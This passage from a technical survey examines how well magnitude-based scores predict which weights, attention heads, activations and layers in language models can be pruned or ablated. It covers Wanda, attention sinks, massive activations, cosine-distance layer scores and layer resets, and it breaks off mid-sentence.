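#### Later pruning work

Wanda does not always improve on magnitude pruning. In *OPTISHEAR*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) pruned half the weights of several newer models. Mistral-7B's accuracy on the seven tasks fell from 60.06% to 57.24% with magnitude pruning and to 54.20% with Wanda. Wanda did better on two harder tests, scoring 22.74% against 15.53% on GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems) and 53.05% against 50.83% on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects). On LLaMA-3-8B, Wanda reduced accuracy on the seven tasks from 64.21% to 49.66%, a much larger loss than on the first LLaMA models. Liu and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the weights are distributed. They searched automatically for a better way to combine weight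 size and input norm in each model, and pruning with the resulting formulas left accuracy at 59.33% on Mistral-7B and 55.50% on LLaMA-3-8B.

Wanda compares weights only within one output, so its scores don't show whether one layer matters more than another, and it removes the same share of weights from every layer. Kang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Pruning Discovery for Large Language Models*, found that this worsens results at high sparsity. They pruned less from layers in which a few weights are much larger than the rest, and more from the others. With 60% of the weights removed, this reduced Wanda's perplexity on LLaMA-2-7B from 9.71 to 8.89.

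*F-WANDA* (2026) adds some of the missing sensitivity by weighting Wanda's score with Fisher information, which is computed from gradients. At 50% sparsity, this raised MMLU accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on LLaMA-2-7B and 1.4 points on the 13B version. Each figure comes from a single run. The extra backward pass made pruning take about 2.4 times as long as with Wanda.

Estimating the local error from pruning more accurately does not always produce a better model. In attention, queries and keys act only through their product, but Wanda scores their weights separately. *QK-Wanda* (Ilin and Richtárik, 2026) scored each using information from the other. Across 15 models, this cut the error in the query-key products by an average of 60% at 50% sparsity. Accuracy rose by 5.94 points on Llama 2 70B at 80% sparsity, but performance improved much less elsewhere, which Ilin and Richtárik take as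 a sign that local error predicts model quality poorly.

### Attention heads

An attention head uses its attention weights to average value vectors, so its output depends on the lengths of those vectors as well as on the weights. The weights are the obvious statistic to examine, since they are easy to plot and seem to show what the head is doing, but they don't include those lengths.

Suppose a head gives 95% of its attention to the first token, whose value vector has a norm of 0.02, and 5% to tokens whose value vectors have a norm of 2. Its output norm is at most 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 2, or about 0.12. Another head that spreads its attention evenly over tokens with value norms of 2 can produce an output norm of up to 2. The first head has the more striking attention pattern but adds very little to the residual stream. Large value vectors do not guarantee a large output, because vectors that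 point in opposite directions can cancel when averaged.

#### Attention sinks

Patterns like the first head's are common. An attention sink is a token that attracts heavy attention although it has little meaning, usually the first token and sometimes a punctuation mark. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing to contribute at some token must still attend to something. If it attends to a token with a near-zero value vector, it adds almost nothing.

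*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) tests this explanation on an artificial task with a dedicated sink token. The trained model gave the sink 99.29% of its attention when the correct response was to leave the residual stream unchanged, and 1.22% when attention had to change it. Replacing the sink's value vector with an ordinary one greatly changed the output. The sink mattered because its value vector added little or nothing to the stream, which the attention weights don't show.

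#### Twelve scores for inactive heads

*Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defined six scores and compared attention weights with other signs that a head is doing nothing.

| Score | Sign of an inactive head |
|---|---|
| Average attention to the first token | High |
| Average entropy of the attention weights | Low, meaning attention falls on few tokens |
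| Norm of the first token's value vector | Low |
| Average norm of the value vectors | Low |
| Output norm at the last token | Low |
| Average output norm over all tokens | Low |

Each score also has a normalized version, divided by the average for the heads in the same layer, which makes 12 scores in total. The division matters because the typical size of a norm varies with depth. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues note that in Llama-3.2-3B, a value vector with a norm of 1.0 may be the largest in the first layer and the smallest in the last.

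For example, suppose the heads of an early layer have output norms of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0, and those of a late layer have 1.0, 4 and 7. A cutoff of 1.1 removes the whole early layer and one head from the late one. After division by the layer averages (0.53 and 4), the early head with norm 1.0 scores 1.9 and the late head with the same norm scores 0.25. This adjustment makes sense because a component's norm matters only relative to that of the rest of the residual stream, which differs between layers. However, the scores in every layer average exactly 1, so if all the heads in a layer were equally useless, none of them would stand out.

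Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested the scores on 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each score, they set a series of cutoffs that selected up to 30% of the heads. They ran the models on MMLU with the output of every selected head set to zero, and recorded how many heads they could zero before average accuracy fell by more than 1%. They selected heads separately for each input, so a head could be zeroed on one question and active on the next.

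They could zero 12.18% of the heads on average using the best score for each model other than first-token attention, compared with 4.61% using first-token attention alone. The 12.18% is somewhat inflated because they chose the best of 11 scores for each model after seeing the results. However, one score, average output norm divided by the layer average, was the best of the 12 for eight of the 14 models and among the top three for 13. First-token attention came out ahead in three models, by at most 1.17 percentage points. The ordering was the same on two other multiple-choice tests, of physical common sense (PIQA) and pronoun resolution (WinoGrande).

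| Test | Heads zeroed using first-token attention | Heads zeroed using the best other score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.61% | 12.18% |
| PIQA | 10.01% | 21.38% |
| WinoGrande | 6.90% | 14.45% |

The gap was widest in the OLMo-2 models. In the instruction-tuned version, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could remove only 1.46% of heads when they selected them by first-token attention, compared with 19.54% by output norm. These models also have attention sinks at later positions, which a first-token score misses. The cutoffs for first-token attention also did not transfer between tests. To select 15% of the heads in the instruction-tuned model, the researchers needed a cutoff of 0.077 on MMLU and 0.265 on PIQA. For the normalized output norm, the cutoffs were 0.457 and 0.435.

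The test measured each head's output before the head's output matrix. As with weight norms, rescaling the value and output matrices can change this measurement without changing what the head adds to the stream. A repeat of the test on three models took the norm after the output matrix, where such rescaling has no effect. The average share of removable heads was 8.29%, against 8.60% with the original measurement, so rescaling made little difference in these models.

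Magnitude screening succeeded here because zeroing an output that is already close to zero changes it only slightly. By the first-order formula, such a small change can do harm only if the model is unusually sensitive in that direction, and these models mostly were not, at least for the smallest outputs.

The result concerns only the bottom of the ranking, since Sandoval-Segura and colleagues did not test whether the heads with the largest outputs are the most necessary. The selection also changed with the input, and some heads are active on code but not on prose, so the result does not imply that a fixed 12% of heads could be deleted permanently. The tests required the model only to assign probabilities to a few possible answers. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues warn that in longer generation, wrongly silencing one head could spoil all the text that follows.

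#### What attention weights can still tell

*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) compares each head's attention to the first token, its sink score, with the effect of ablating that head alone on MMLU. In the deeper layers, ablating heads with high sink scores consistently had little effect. This is compatible with the weaker result from Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, who removed many heads at once, often from OLMo-2 models whose sinks are not at the first token. A high sink score in a deep layer is a reasonable sign that a head is dispensable, but many dispensable heads have low scores.

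The variance of a head's attention is useful for choosing which heads can use fixed attention patterns. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) replaces the attention patterns of some heads in Qwen3-4B with their averages, a kind of mean ablation applied to the attention weights. Choosing heads by variance gave higher accuracy than choosing them by a score based on the divergence between distributions in all 15 comparisons. On a sentiment test, the variance method lost at most 3.21 percentage points, while the divergence method lost about 25.6 points when it replaced 20% of the heads. The heads still received new value vectors for each input, so their outputs were not constant.

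Strong attention to a meaningful token does not establish that the model needs that attention head. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) examines heads in EuroLLM 1.7B that attend from an ambiguous word to the earlier phrase that determines its translation. Reducing that attention did not significantly lower accuracy, even though the heads appeared to be doing what the task required. The paper suggests this is because other heads attend to the same phrase.

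*Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports a similar case in image generators. It identifies the tokens that receive the most attention in each head at each generation step, then blocks all attention to them. Blocking the top five tokens, the strongest version of the test, lowered one quality score by 0.0020 and raised another by 0.0011. The first change was statistically detectable but far too small to suggest that the images depended on those tokens.

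### Massive activations

Massive activations are the spikes that led Yu and colleagues to super weights, and they are so large that every magnitude screen ranks them first. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), whose team overlaps with Wanda's, named them in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. Their working definition is a value in the residual stream that exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude.

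In LLaMA2-7B, the four largest values in one layer's output were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the median was 0.2. These massive activations always appear in the same two coordinates, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. They arise abruptly in an early layer and stay nearly constant until the last few layers. Super weights are one source of them. Massive activations differ from the outlier features that motivated Wanda, which are large at many tokens. None of the ten outlier features that Sun and colleagues found in LLaMA2-7B shares a coordinate with a massive activation.

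#### Setting them to zero and to their mean

Sun and colleagues altered the massive activations at the layer where they first appear, then let the rest of the model run normally. In one test they set the activations to zero, and in the other they fixed them at their averages over 100 text samples.

| Intervention | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
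|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting at most four massive activations to zero in LLaMA2-7B destroyed its ability to predict text, while zeroing the same number of median-sized activations had no effect. Replacing the massive activations with constants had almost no effect either. The model's predictions therefore depend on these large values being present, but not on how their exact size varies with the input. Ranking activations by norm predicts the effects of zero ablation, but it is a badly misleading guide to where the model keeps information about its input.

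Screening by standard deviation does not solve the problem, because a massive activation can still rank far above ordinary ones. The largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,556.8, with a standard deviation of 141.0. That standard deviation was only 5.5% of the mean, but over 200 times the roughly 0.6 measured for more ordinary activations.

Such large variation can matter so little because RMSNorm divides each token's coordinates by their root mean square. When two of the 4,096 coordinates in LLaMA2-7B's residual stream are near 2,557 and −1,507, they almost entirely determine the divisor, which is about 46. After normalization they become roughly 55 and −32. If both grow by 5%, the divisor grows by about 5% too, and their normalized values barely change. But if both are set to zero and the remaining coordinates have a typical size of 0.5, the divisor drops from 46 to 0.5, and every remaining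 coordinate of that token reaches the next layer about 90 times larger.

The mean intervention changes the values of the massive activations but not which tokens have them. In LLaMA2-7B, one of those tokens is the first full stop or line break, whose position varies with the text. The experiment shows that the values carry little information, but it does not test whether the positions carry any. In LLaMA2-13B, massive activations appear only on the first token, so their position cannot carry information.

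#### The link to attention sinks

Sun and colleagues found that attention concentrates on tokens with massive activations, starting in the layer after those activations appear. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) confirms the connection by intervention. Removing what the first MLP layer of LLaMA3 8B adds to the first token prevented the massive activation, and no attention sink formed in any later layer. One plausible reason the models need these large constants is that they give heads somewhere to send unneeded attention.

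If massive activations serve as constants, a different constant should work as well. Sun and colleagues trained models with an extra key and value vector in each head, learned as explicit constants, and massive activations no longer developed. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) notes that this evidence came only from GPT-2 and reports that the remedy was ineffective in some other settings. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that a token with a massive activation keeps nearly the same residual-stream vector across layers and across very different inputs. Loosening this consistency improved performance on several tasks, so a model may benefit from having the constant but not from its being so rigid.

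#### Results in other models

Owen and colleagues repeated the two interventions on a much wider range of models, this time including the token that normally marks the start of the input. Substituting the fixed mean was again harmless, but the effect of zeroing varied greatly between models. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text for six of the models.

| Model | Original | Set to zero | Set to mean |
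|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,976.89 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

All six models have activations that meet the same definition of massive, but even two sizes of Gemma-2 behave differently, so meeting the definition does not establish that a model needs those activations. The Gemma-3 models are an even clearer false positive. Their activations can exceed 65,536, which is too large for a common 16-bit number format, but zeroing the massive activations in the 12-billion-parameter version raised perplexity only from 5.49 to 5.52.

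Owen and colleagues found only a weak pattern separating models that are harmed by zeroing their massive activations from models that are not. Zeroing tends to do more harm when these activations rise quickly in the first layers, stay level, and fall quickly at the end. Gemma-7B is an exception: its largest activations peak in the last layer, yet zeroing ruins its performance. Without a reliable predictor, researchers have to run the intervention on each model.

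### The largest channel in two similar models

A May 2026 comparison of two models with nearly identical architectures supports the same point. Llama-3.1-8B writes one token at a time, from left to right. LLaDA-8B is a diffusion language model, which starts from a masked sequence and fills it in over several passes. In *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026) removed the channel with the largest activations from each model and tested both on a small subset of GSM8K.

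| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 83% | 0% | −83 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 79% | −4 points |

Without the channel, LLaDA answered a question about the price of glasses by repeating the word "buy". Llama's performance dropped so little that the drop could be partly noise, given the small sample.

The two channels have the same rank, but LLaDA's is up to five times larger than the next largest and stays large at every token position through the first half of the layers. In Llama, several channels are of similar size, and the largest one changes from layer to layer. A channel's lead over the others may therefore be more informative than its rank, although one pair of models is not enough to establish that. When Owen and colleagues zeroed the massive activations in two smaller models from the closely related Llama-3.2 series, perplexity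 rose into the thousands, so the small loss in Llama does not mean that it could do without all its largest activations.

Conzelmann and colleagues compare LLaDA's channel to a constant bias, but they also describe it as a carrier of information. Removing the channel cannot show which description is right, because it removes both the constant and any variation around it. Fixing the channel at its mean could, because that removes only the variation. Conzelmann and colleagues attribute LLaDA's unusual layers to diffusion training, and a comparison of two 160-million-parameter models that differed only in training method supports part of that explanation. The small diffusion model had the same kind of redundancy in its early layers as LLaDA but no dominant channel, which they attribute to its size.

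LLaDA is otherwise hard to damage. After Wanda deleted half the weights of both models, LLaDA scored almost twice as high as Llama on GSM8K. Wanda scores each weight by multiplying it by the norm of its input, so it gives very high scores to the weights applied to LLaDA's dominant channel and keeps them.

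## Distances between layers and between checkpoints

Researchers also rank layers by distance. They may compare the residual stream before and after a layer to measure how far the layer moves it. Or they may compare the layer's weights at two checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at different points in training, to measure how far training moved the weights.

### The cosine-distance score

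The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The cosine-distance score of a layer is

score = 1 − average over tokens of cos(stream before the layer, stream after the layer)

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, called this score Block Influence and treated layers with low scores as unimportant.

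The score depends on the length of the layer's output relative to the length of the stream. If a layer adds a vector that is perpendicular to the stream and *r* times as long, the cosine is 1/√(1 + *r*²), and for small *r* the score is about *r*²/2. An addition one tenth as long as the stream therefore scores about 0.005.

A change in length alone does not affect the score. A layer that doubles every vector in the stream scores 0, and the normalization step before the next layer removes the doubling from that layer's input. However, later layers add their outputs to a stream twice as long, so those outputs count for about half as much. A score of 0 therefore does not quite guarantee that removing the layer is harmless.

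Cosine similarity was chosen because it ignores length. *Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models* (2024) points out that dot products tend to be higher in deep layers and Euclidean distances smaller in early ones, which biases both measures. Cosine similarity also picked out the same layers whichever pretraining data the researchers used, but this consistency does not show that it correctly identifies which layers matter.

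### Deleting whole layers

Men and colleagues ran text from PG19, a collection of books, through each model and computed every layer's score. They then deleted the lowest-scoring layers without retraining the models. The table shows results for two Llama 2 models, with 9 of 32 layers deleted from the smaller and 10 of 40 from the larger.

| Test | 7B before | 7B after | 13B before | 13B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
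| MMLU (multiple choice) | 45.39 | 43.96 | 55.00 | 54.69 |
| XSum (summarization) | 19.40 | 0.67 | 23.45 | 17.59 |
| Average of 13 tests | 47.78 | 41.24 | 55.14 | 50.53 |

The paper's introduction gives a larger drop on MMLU for the 13B model, from 55.0 to 52.2. By either figure, a quarter of the layers seem almost unnecessary for multiple-choice questions, but the 7B model could no longer summarize. Men and colleagues suspect that errors accumulate when a model writes longer text. Deleting nine layers from a compressed version of the 7B model raised perplexity from 8.03 to 40.78 but left MMLU accuracy at about 43%, so a researcher who tested only MMLU would have concluded that those layers did nothing.

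The same paper compared several ways of ranking layers. Ranking by the length of a layer's output relative to the stream worked nearly as well as the cosine-distance score, as expected from the formula above. Deleting the deepest layers first, which is the same as ranking by the length of the stream, did well on MMLU but worse on perplexity.

In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) scored each block of consecutive layers by the angle between the stream entering it and the stream leaving it. To delete *n* layers, they removed the *n*-layer block with the smallest angle, then "healed" the model with a short period of fine-tuning. They also tried a simpler rule, deleting the deepest layers except the last before healing. Scoring blocks can find redundancy that individual scores miss. If one layer adds a vector and the next subtracts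 it, each has a positive score, but the pair leaves the stream unchanged.

### Why later layers look inactive

Every layer adds to the residual stream, so the stream's norm tends to grow with depth. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) explains that in a newly initialized model, early and late layers produce outputs with about the same norm because each layer normalizes its input. The late outputs are added to a stream with a larger norm, so they change its direction less. Training could compensate by enlarging the weights of later layers, but weight decay discourages that.

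Suppose every layer adds a vector of length 1, perpendicular to everything already in the stream. After *L* layers the stream has length √*L*, and the cosine between the next layer's input and output is √(*L*/(*L* + 1)), an expression that also appears in the analysis by Men and colleagues. One minus this cosine is 0.106 for the fifth layer and 0.008 for the sixty-fifth, although both add a vector of the same length.

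The drop in the score exaggerates the difference between these two layers. After the last layer, the final normalization divides the whole stream by a single number, so it shortens both vectors by the same factor before they reach the unembedding matrix. Their lengths are therefore no reason to expect the earlier one to affect the logits more. The fifth layer's one advantage is that sixty more layers can use its output, but the angle does not measure how much they do.

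There is also evidence that deep layers really do less. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) argues that models make poor use of their deep layers because of this growth in the stream, and that weight decay keeps later layers from producing outputs with large enough norms to have much influence. Men and colleagues removed layers one at a time from Llama2-7B and Baichuan2-7B and found that, for most middle and later layers, the removal did little damage. Growth in the stream can therefore make a layer both look inactive and have less influence, and the score alone cannot separate the two effects.

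The last layer is an exception to the trend with depth. Removing it from Llama2-7B raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37. Removing only its attention heads raised perplexity to 7.65, while removing only its MLP raised it to 12.35. Men and colleagues suggest that this MLP works as part of the final step that turns the residual stream into token scores.

Some researchers still infer inactivity directly from similarity. In *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, Shao, Wang and Fang (2026) measured the cosine similarity between adjacent layers in two models and labelled late reasoning layers "idle" where the similarity exceeded 95%. By the formula above, a layer can add a perpendicular vector about a third as long as the stream and still leave a cosine of 0.95. Whether such a substantial change matters depends on how the later layers and the output respond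 to it.

### A few coordinates can dominate the cosine

The dot product is a sum over coordinates, so one very large coordinate can determine almost all of it. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured this in four transformer language models. They compared the vectors of randomly chosen pairs of tokens at the same layer and calculated how much of the average similarity came from each of the 768 coordinates. In two layers of XLNet, a single coordinate contributed 99% or more. In GPT-2's final layer, three coordinates contributed about 97%.

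These coordinates also affected which tokens looked similar. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top coordinate from XLNet's final layer, the new similarities between tokens explained only 2.8% of the variation in the old ones.

They then set individual coordinates to zero and measured the change in the model's next-token or missing-word probabilities. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity barely changed the predictions. This mismatch was milder in BERT. Across the models, removing a dominant coordinate often changed the predictions more than removing an ordinary one, but not in proportion to its share of the similarity.

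This result seems to conflict with the collapse of LLaMA2-7B when Sun and colleagues zeroed its massive activations, but the two interventions differ. Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed the coordinate's learned scale and constant in a normalization step, which leaves that step's divisor unchanged. Sun and colleagues zeroed the value in the stream itself, in an early layer, so the divisor shrank and all the other coordinates grew.

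Timkey and van Schijndel compared different tokens, but the same arithmetic applies to one token before and after a layer. In XLNet's final layer, the largest coordinate averages 180, while the others average about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. Suppose a layer left the coordinate of 180 unchanged and replaced the other 767 values with unrelated values of the same typical size. The cosine between its input and output would still be about 0.986, so the layer's score would be only 0.014.

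This distorts layer rankings more when more tokens have such a coordinate. In LLaMA2-7B, only one or two tokens per text have massive activations, so these activations should have little effect on an average over all tokens. The dominant channel in LLaDA-8B is large at every position through the first half of the layers, which could make those layers look less active than they are.

### A theorem about low scores

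Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, tested the cosine-distance score against the effect of removing layers. They first proved that, for any set of distinct inputs with class labels and any positive number ε, however small, there is a transformer that classifies every input correctly and has a layer with a score of exactly ε, lower than any other layer's. Removing that layer makes the transformer classify every input incorrectly.

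In the construction, later layers amplify the small change that the crucial layer makes. Hinostroza and colleagues call this amplification a snowball effect. Other layers make large changes in coordinates that do not affect the prediction, which raises those layers' scores.

A small example shows both effects. A stream starts at (10, 0, 0), and three layers act on it in turn. The model gives the correct answer, "yes", if the third coordinate ends above 5.

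| Layer | What it does | Score | Answer if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Adds 0.05 to the third coordinate | 0.00001 | Wrong |
| B | Multiplies the third coordinate by 200 | 0.29 | Wrong |
| C | Adds 10 to the second coordinate | 0.18 | Correct |

Pruning the lowest-scoring layer would remove A and break the model, while removing C would not change the answer. The score again fails to account for sensitivity. Layer B makes the output 200 times more sensitive to A's contribution, and nothing after C depends on what C adds.

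The theorem shows that no positive score, however low, proves by itself that a layer is unnecessary. It does not show how common necessary layers with low scores are in ordinarily trained models.

### How often the score misjudges layers

Hinostroza and colleagues removed layers one at a time from three language models, Pythia, Mistral and OLMo, and measured accuracy on ten datasets, which included web text, code, mathematics, and multiple-choice questions about science and common sense. They left out the first two and last two layers of each model because these are obviously important and would have been outliers, leaving 28 layers per model.

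| Model | Correlation between cosine-distance score and change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pythia | −0.46 |
| Mistral | −0.23 |
| OLMo | −0.15 |

The negative signs appear to mean that removing layers with higher scores tended to cause larger losses, as the score's users would expect. But the relationship is weak. Based on the squared correlations, a linear fit to the scores would account for about 21% of the variation in Pythia, 5% in Mistral and 2% in OLMo.

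Hinostroza and colleagues also ranked the layers from least to most relevant by each measure. The cosine-distance score gave the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. This test is demanding because two layers with almost the same effect can easily swap places, and a random ordering of 28 layers would be wrong 96.4% of the time. After they set aside the less serious errors, the score was still wrong in 53.6% of cases, which is a better guide to how often the ranking would mislead someone.

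Layer 16 of OLMo is the most striking false negative. It has one of the lower cosine-distance scores, yet removing it reduced accuracy by 66% on average across the ten datasets. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy fell to chance. Hinostroza and colleagues attribute this to the snowball effect.

Leaving out the outermost layers affects how these numbers compare with those of Men and colleagues, who reported a positive relationship between a layer's score and the rise in perplexity after its removal. If a model's first and last layers have high scores and removing them raises perplexity greatly, including them will strengthen the correlation. Including them is fair when judging how well the score ranks all of a model's layers, but a researcher who already knows that those layers matter needs a score that works on the rest.

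#### The same layer on different tasks

Hinostroza and colleagues revisited a study by He and colleagues (2024), who had plotted cosine-distance scores for several datasets and concluded that much the same layers matter whatever the task. But the effect of removing a layer differed between datasets. Without layer 14, OLMo's accuracy fell by about 41% on a mathematics dataset but by only about 1% on a code dataset. Removing layer 23 from Mistral improved its accuracy on the mathematics dataset by about 25% and reduced it on the code dataset by about 6%.

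The cosine-distance score can stay constant in such cases because it measures how much the layer changes the stream, which may be similar for code and mathematics. It does not measure whether that change helps with the answer.

This also affects conclusions about reasoning. Gromov and colleagues found that Llama-2-70B kept its accuracy on MMLU when they began deleting layers, but its accuracy on GSM8K and HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, fell immediately. They took this as a sign that reasoning needs the deeper layers. Hinostroza and colleagues repeated the comparison on LLaMA-3-8B, choosing layers by the accuracy lost when each was removed, and could delete 22% of the layers while keeping more than 75% accuracy on HellaSwag. Many of those layers were not necessary for the task, and researchers using the earlier score had deleted the wrong ones. On GSM8K, accuracy held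 up well only for the first two deletions.

### Where the score works

The score works much better for shrinking a model for general use. Hinostroza and colleagues removed 25% of LLaMA-3-8B by several methods, without retraining, and averaged accuracy over eight tests. Most methods chose what to remove using a mixture of training examples from all eight tests, but two versions of their accuracy-based method used examples from a single source.

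| Basis for choosing layers | Data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | None | 69.99% |
| Accuracy after removal | All eight tests | 65.04% |
| Accuracy after removal | ARC-Easy only | 63.18% |
| Cosine-distance score | All eight tests | 60.10% |
| Gradient-based estimate | All eight tests | 56.06% |
| Accuracy after removal | C4 web text only | 50.23% |
| Perplexity after removal | All eight tests | 47.06% |

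The cosine-distance score beat both the gradient-based estimate and the perplexity ranking, even though the perplexity ranking measures the effect of removing each layer. The cosine-distance result stayed near 60% whatever the data. Ranking layers by accuracy after removal gave the best result with suitable data but one of the worst with web text. Ablation on the wrong inputs can therefore be a poorer guide than a score that takes little compute, because it accurately measures necessity for a task other than the one being tested.

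Pruning with the cosine-distance score was also faster, taking 8.64 minutes on average, against 4.6 hours with the accuracy-based method. The accuracy-based method had a larger advantage in accuracy when the researchers pruned separately for each task, averaging 67.49% against 59.54% for the cosine-distance score.

*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) also supports Block Influence, finding it better for choosing layers to skip than a measure of how much each layer contributes to the stream's overall development. This is modest evidence, because the paper does not propose its own measure for pruning.

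These successes are compatible with weak correlations. Pruning requires only a set of layers that can be removed without much harm to the model, and many sets may qualify. Averaging over eight tests also hides the effects of layers that help on one task and hurt on another. Someone who wants to know whether OLMo needs layer 16 to answer science questions, however, needs a measure that is accurate for that layer and that task.

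Good results after healing are weaker evidence for the score. When Hinostroza and colleagues deleted 25% of the layers and then fine-tuned the pruned models, even random deletion became competitive. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the accuracy-based method scored 60.5 and the cosine-distance method 59.6. The choice of layers mattered more when they deleted half the model. The accuracy-based method then scored 42.2, cosine distance 31.2 and random deletion 20.5.

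### Correlations with Fisher scores

*Where to Adapt Matters* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, October 2026) reports a much stronger relationship. The researchers wanted to know which layers to fine-tune for a new task. They measured each layer's sensitivity by its empirical Fisher score, which is the squared gradient of the log probability of the correct response with respect to each weight, averaged over the examples and over all the weights in the layer. They compared these scores with input-output cosine similarity in four models, on mathematics and on code.

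The rank correlations ranged from −0.76 to −0.91. Layers that turned the stream more, and so had lower similarity, tended to have higher Fisher scores. In Llama-3.2-3B, training only the low-similarity layers gave an average accuracy of 66.9% on mathematics tests, compared with 65.8% for standard LoRA training of all layers. On common-sense questions, which the model had not trained on, average accuracy was 59.1% before training, 58.1% after training only the low-similarity layers, and 43.8% after training all layers.

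A Fisher score measures how the output responds to a small change in the weights, whereas removing a layer is a large change. The score can therefore understate or overstate the effect of removal. Suppose a network has one weight *w*, the log probability of the correct answer is −10(*w* − 1)², and training has reached *w* = 1. The gradient and the Fisher score are then both zero, but setting *w* to zero lowers the log probability by 10. Suppose instead that *w* is 0.01 and the log probability rises with *w* at a slope of 10. The Fisher score is then 100, but removing the weight lowers the log probability by only 0.1.

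Cosine distance can therefore track Fisher scores closely and still be a poor predictor of ablation. Pang and colleagues prove a connection between the first two, in the form

Fisher score ≥ *A* × (1 − similarity)

but *A* includes the task's sensitivity to the layer's output, which can vary from layer to layer. The inequality does not guarantee that a layer with lower similarity has a higher Fisher score.

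The measurements also covered different layers and tokens. Pang and colleagues included the first and last layers, where Fisher scores tend to be high and similarity low, which probably strengthens the correlation. They measured similarity only at the last token of each input, while Hinostroza and colleagues averaged over all tokens. The correlation with Fisher scores is compatible with the large effect of removing OLMo's layer 16.

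### Resetting layers to their initial weights

Researchers can test whether a network depends on how a layer changed between checkpoints by restoring that layer's old weights, leaving the rest of the trained network alone, and seeing whether performance falls. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, did this with image classifiers, resetting one layer at a time to the random weights it had before training. They called a layer "critical" if performance fell and "ambient" if performance hardly changed.

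In a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, only the first layer was critical. Researchers could reset the others to their initial weights with little loss of accuracy. When they instead gave any one layer a fresh set of random weights, accuracy fell to the level of guessing. The network still needed its upper layers, even untrained, because the other layers had learned to work with those particular initial weights.

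An ambient layer is thus one whose changes during training are unnecessary, a narrower finding than ablation gives. In ResNets, however, blocks that tolerated a return to their initial weights also tolerated fresh random ones. ResNet blocks add their outputs to a running signal, much as transformer layers do, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the signal passing around the block dominates what the block adds.

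The critical layers varied with the network and the task. They were near the input in VGG networks but spread throughout ResNets. The table gives average error rates after resetting one ResNet block at a time, excluding the first block of each stage.

| Network and dataset | Original error | Average error after reset |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 | 8.54% | 8.74% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 8.40% | 9.77% |
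| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.74% | 38.54% |

Resetting layers hurt the same ResNet-50 design more on ImageNet, the harder dataset, than on CIFAR-10. Resetting all the ambient layers together also worked badly, so a layer that is dispensable alone may be needed when others are reset too. Zhang and colleagues did find another grouping that let them reset about half of ResNet-152's layers with much less harm.

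### Distance from initialization

In the digit network, Zhang and colleagues measured each layer's distance from its initial weights, using both the L2 norm of the difference, adjusted for the number of weights, and the largest change in any single weight. Neither measure had an obvious relationship to the effect of resetting the layer, so the size of a layer's weight change was not a clear guide to whether the layer was critical.

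Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019), in *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, repeated the test on ResNet-18 at a finer scale, resetting individual convolutions instead of whole blocks. Most could be reset to their initial weights with little effect, but at least one could not. The pattern held with a different training algorithm and with a different initialization method. They measured distance by the operator norm, the most that the difference between the initial and trained weights can stretch an input, and again it did not distinguish critical from non-critical modules. The singular values of the weight matrices did not distinguish them either.

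One explanation is that the harm from undoing a change depends on the curvature of the loss as well as the distance, as it does when deleting a weight in Optimal Brain Damage. Resetting a layer that moved far in a flat direction can therefore do less harm than resetting one that moved a little in a sharply curved direction. The quadratic approximation behind this argument is unreliable for changes as large as a full reset, but it shows why distance alone does not determine the harm.

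Chatterji and colleagues proposed a measure that takes the loss into account. They moved a module's weights along a straight line from their trained values towards their initial ones, adding random noise along the way, and checked how far they could go while keeping the training error below a limit. The measure is the smallest achievable value of

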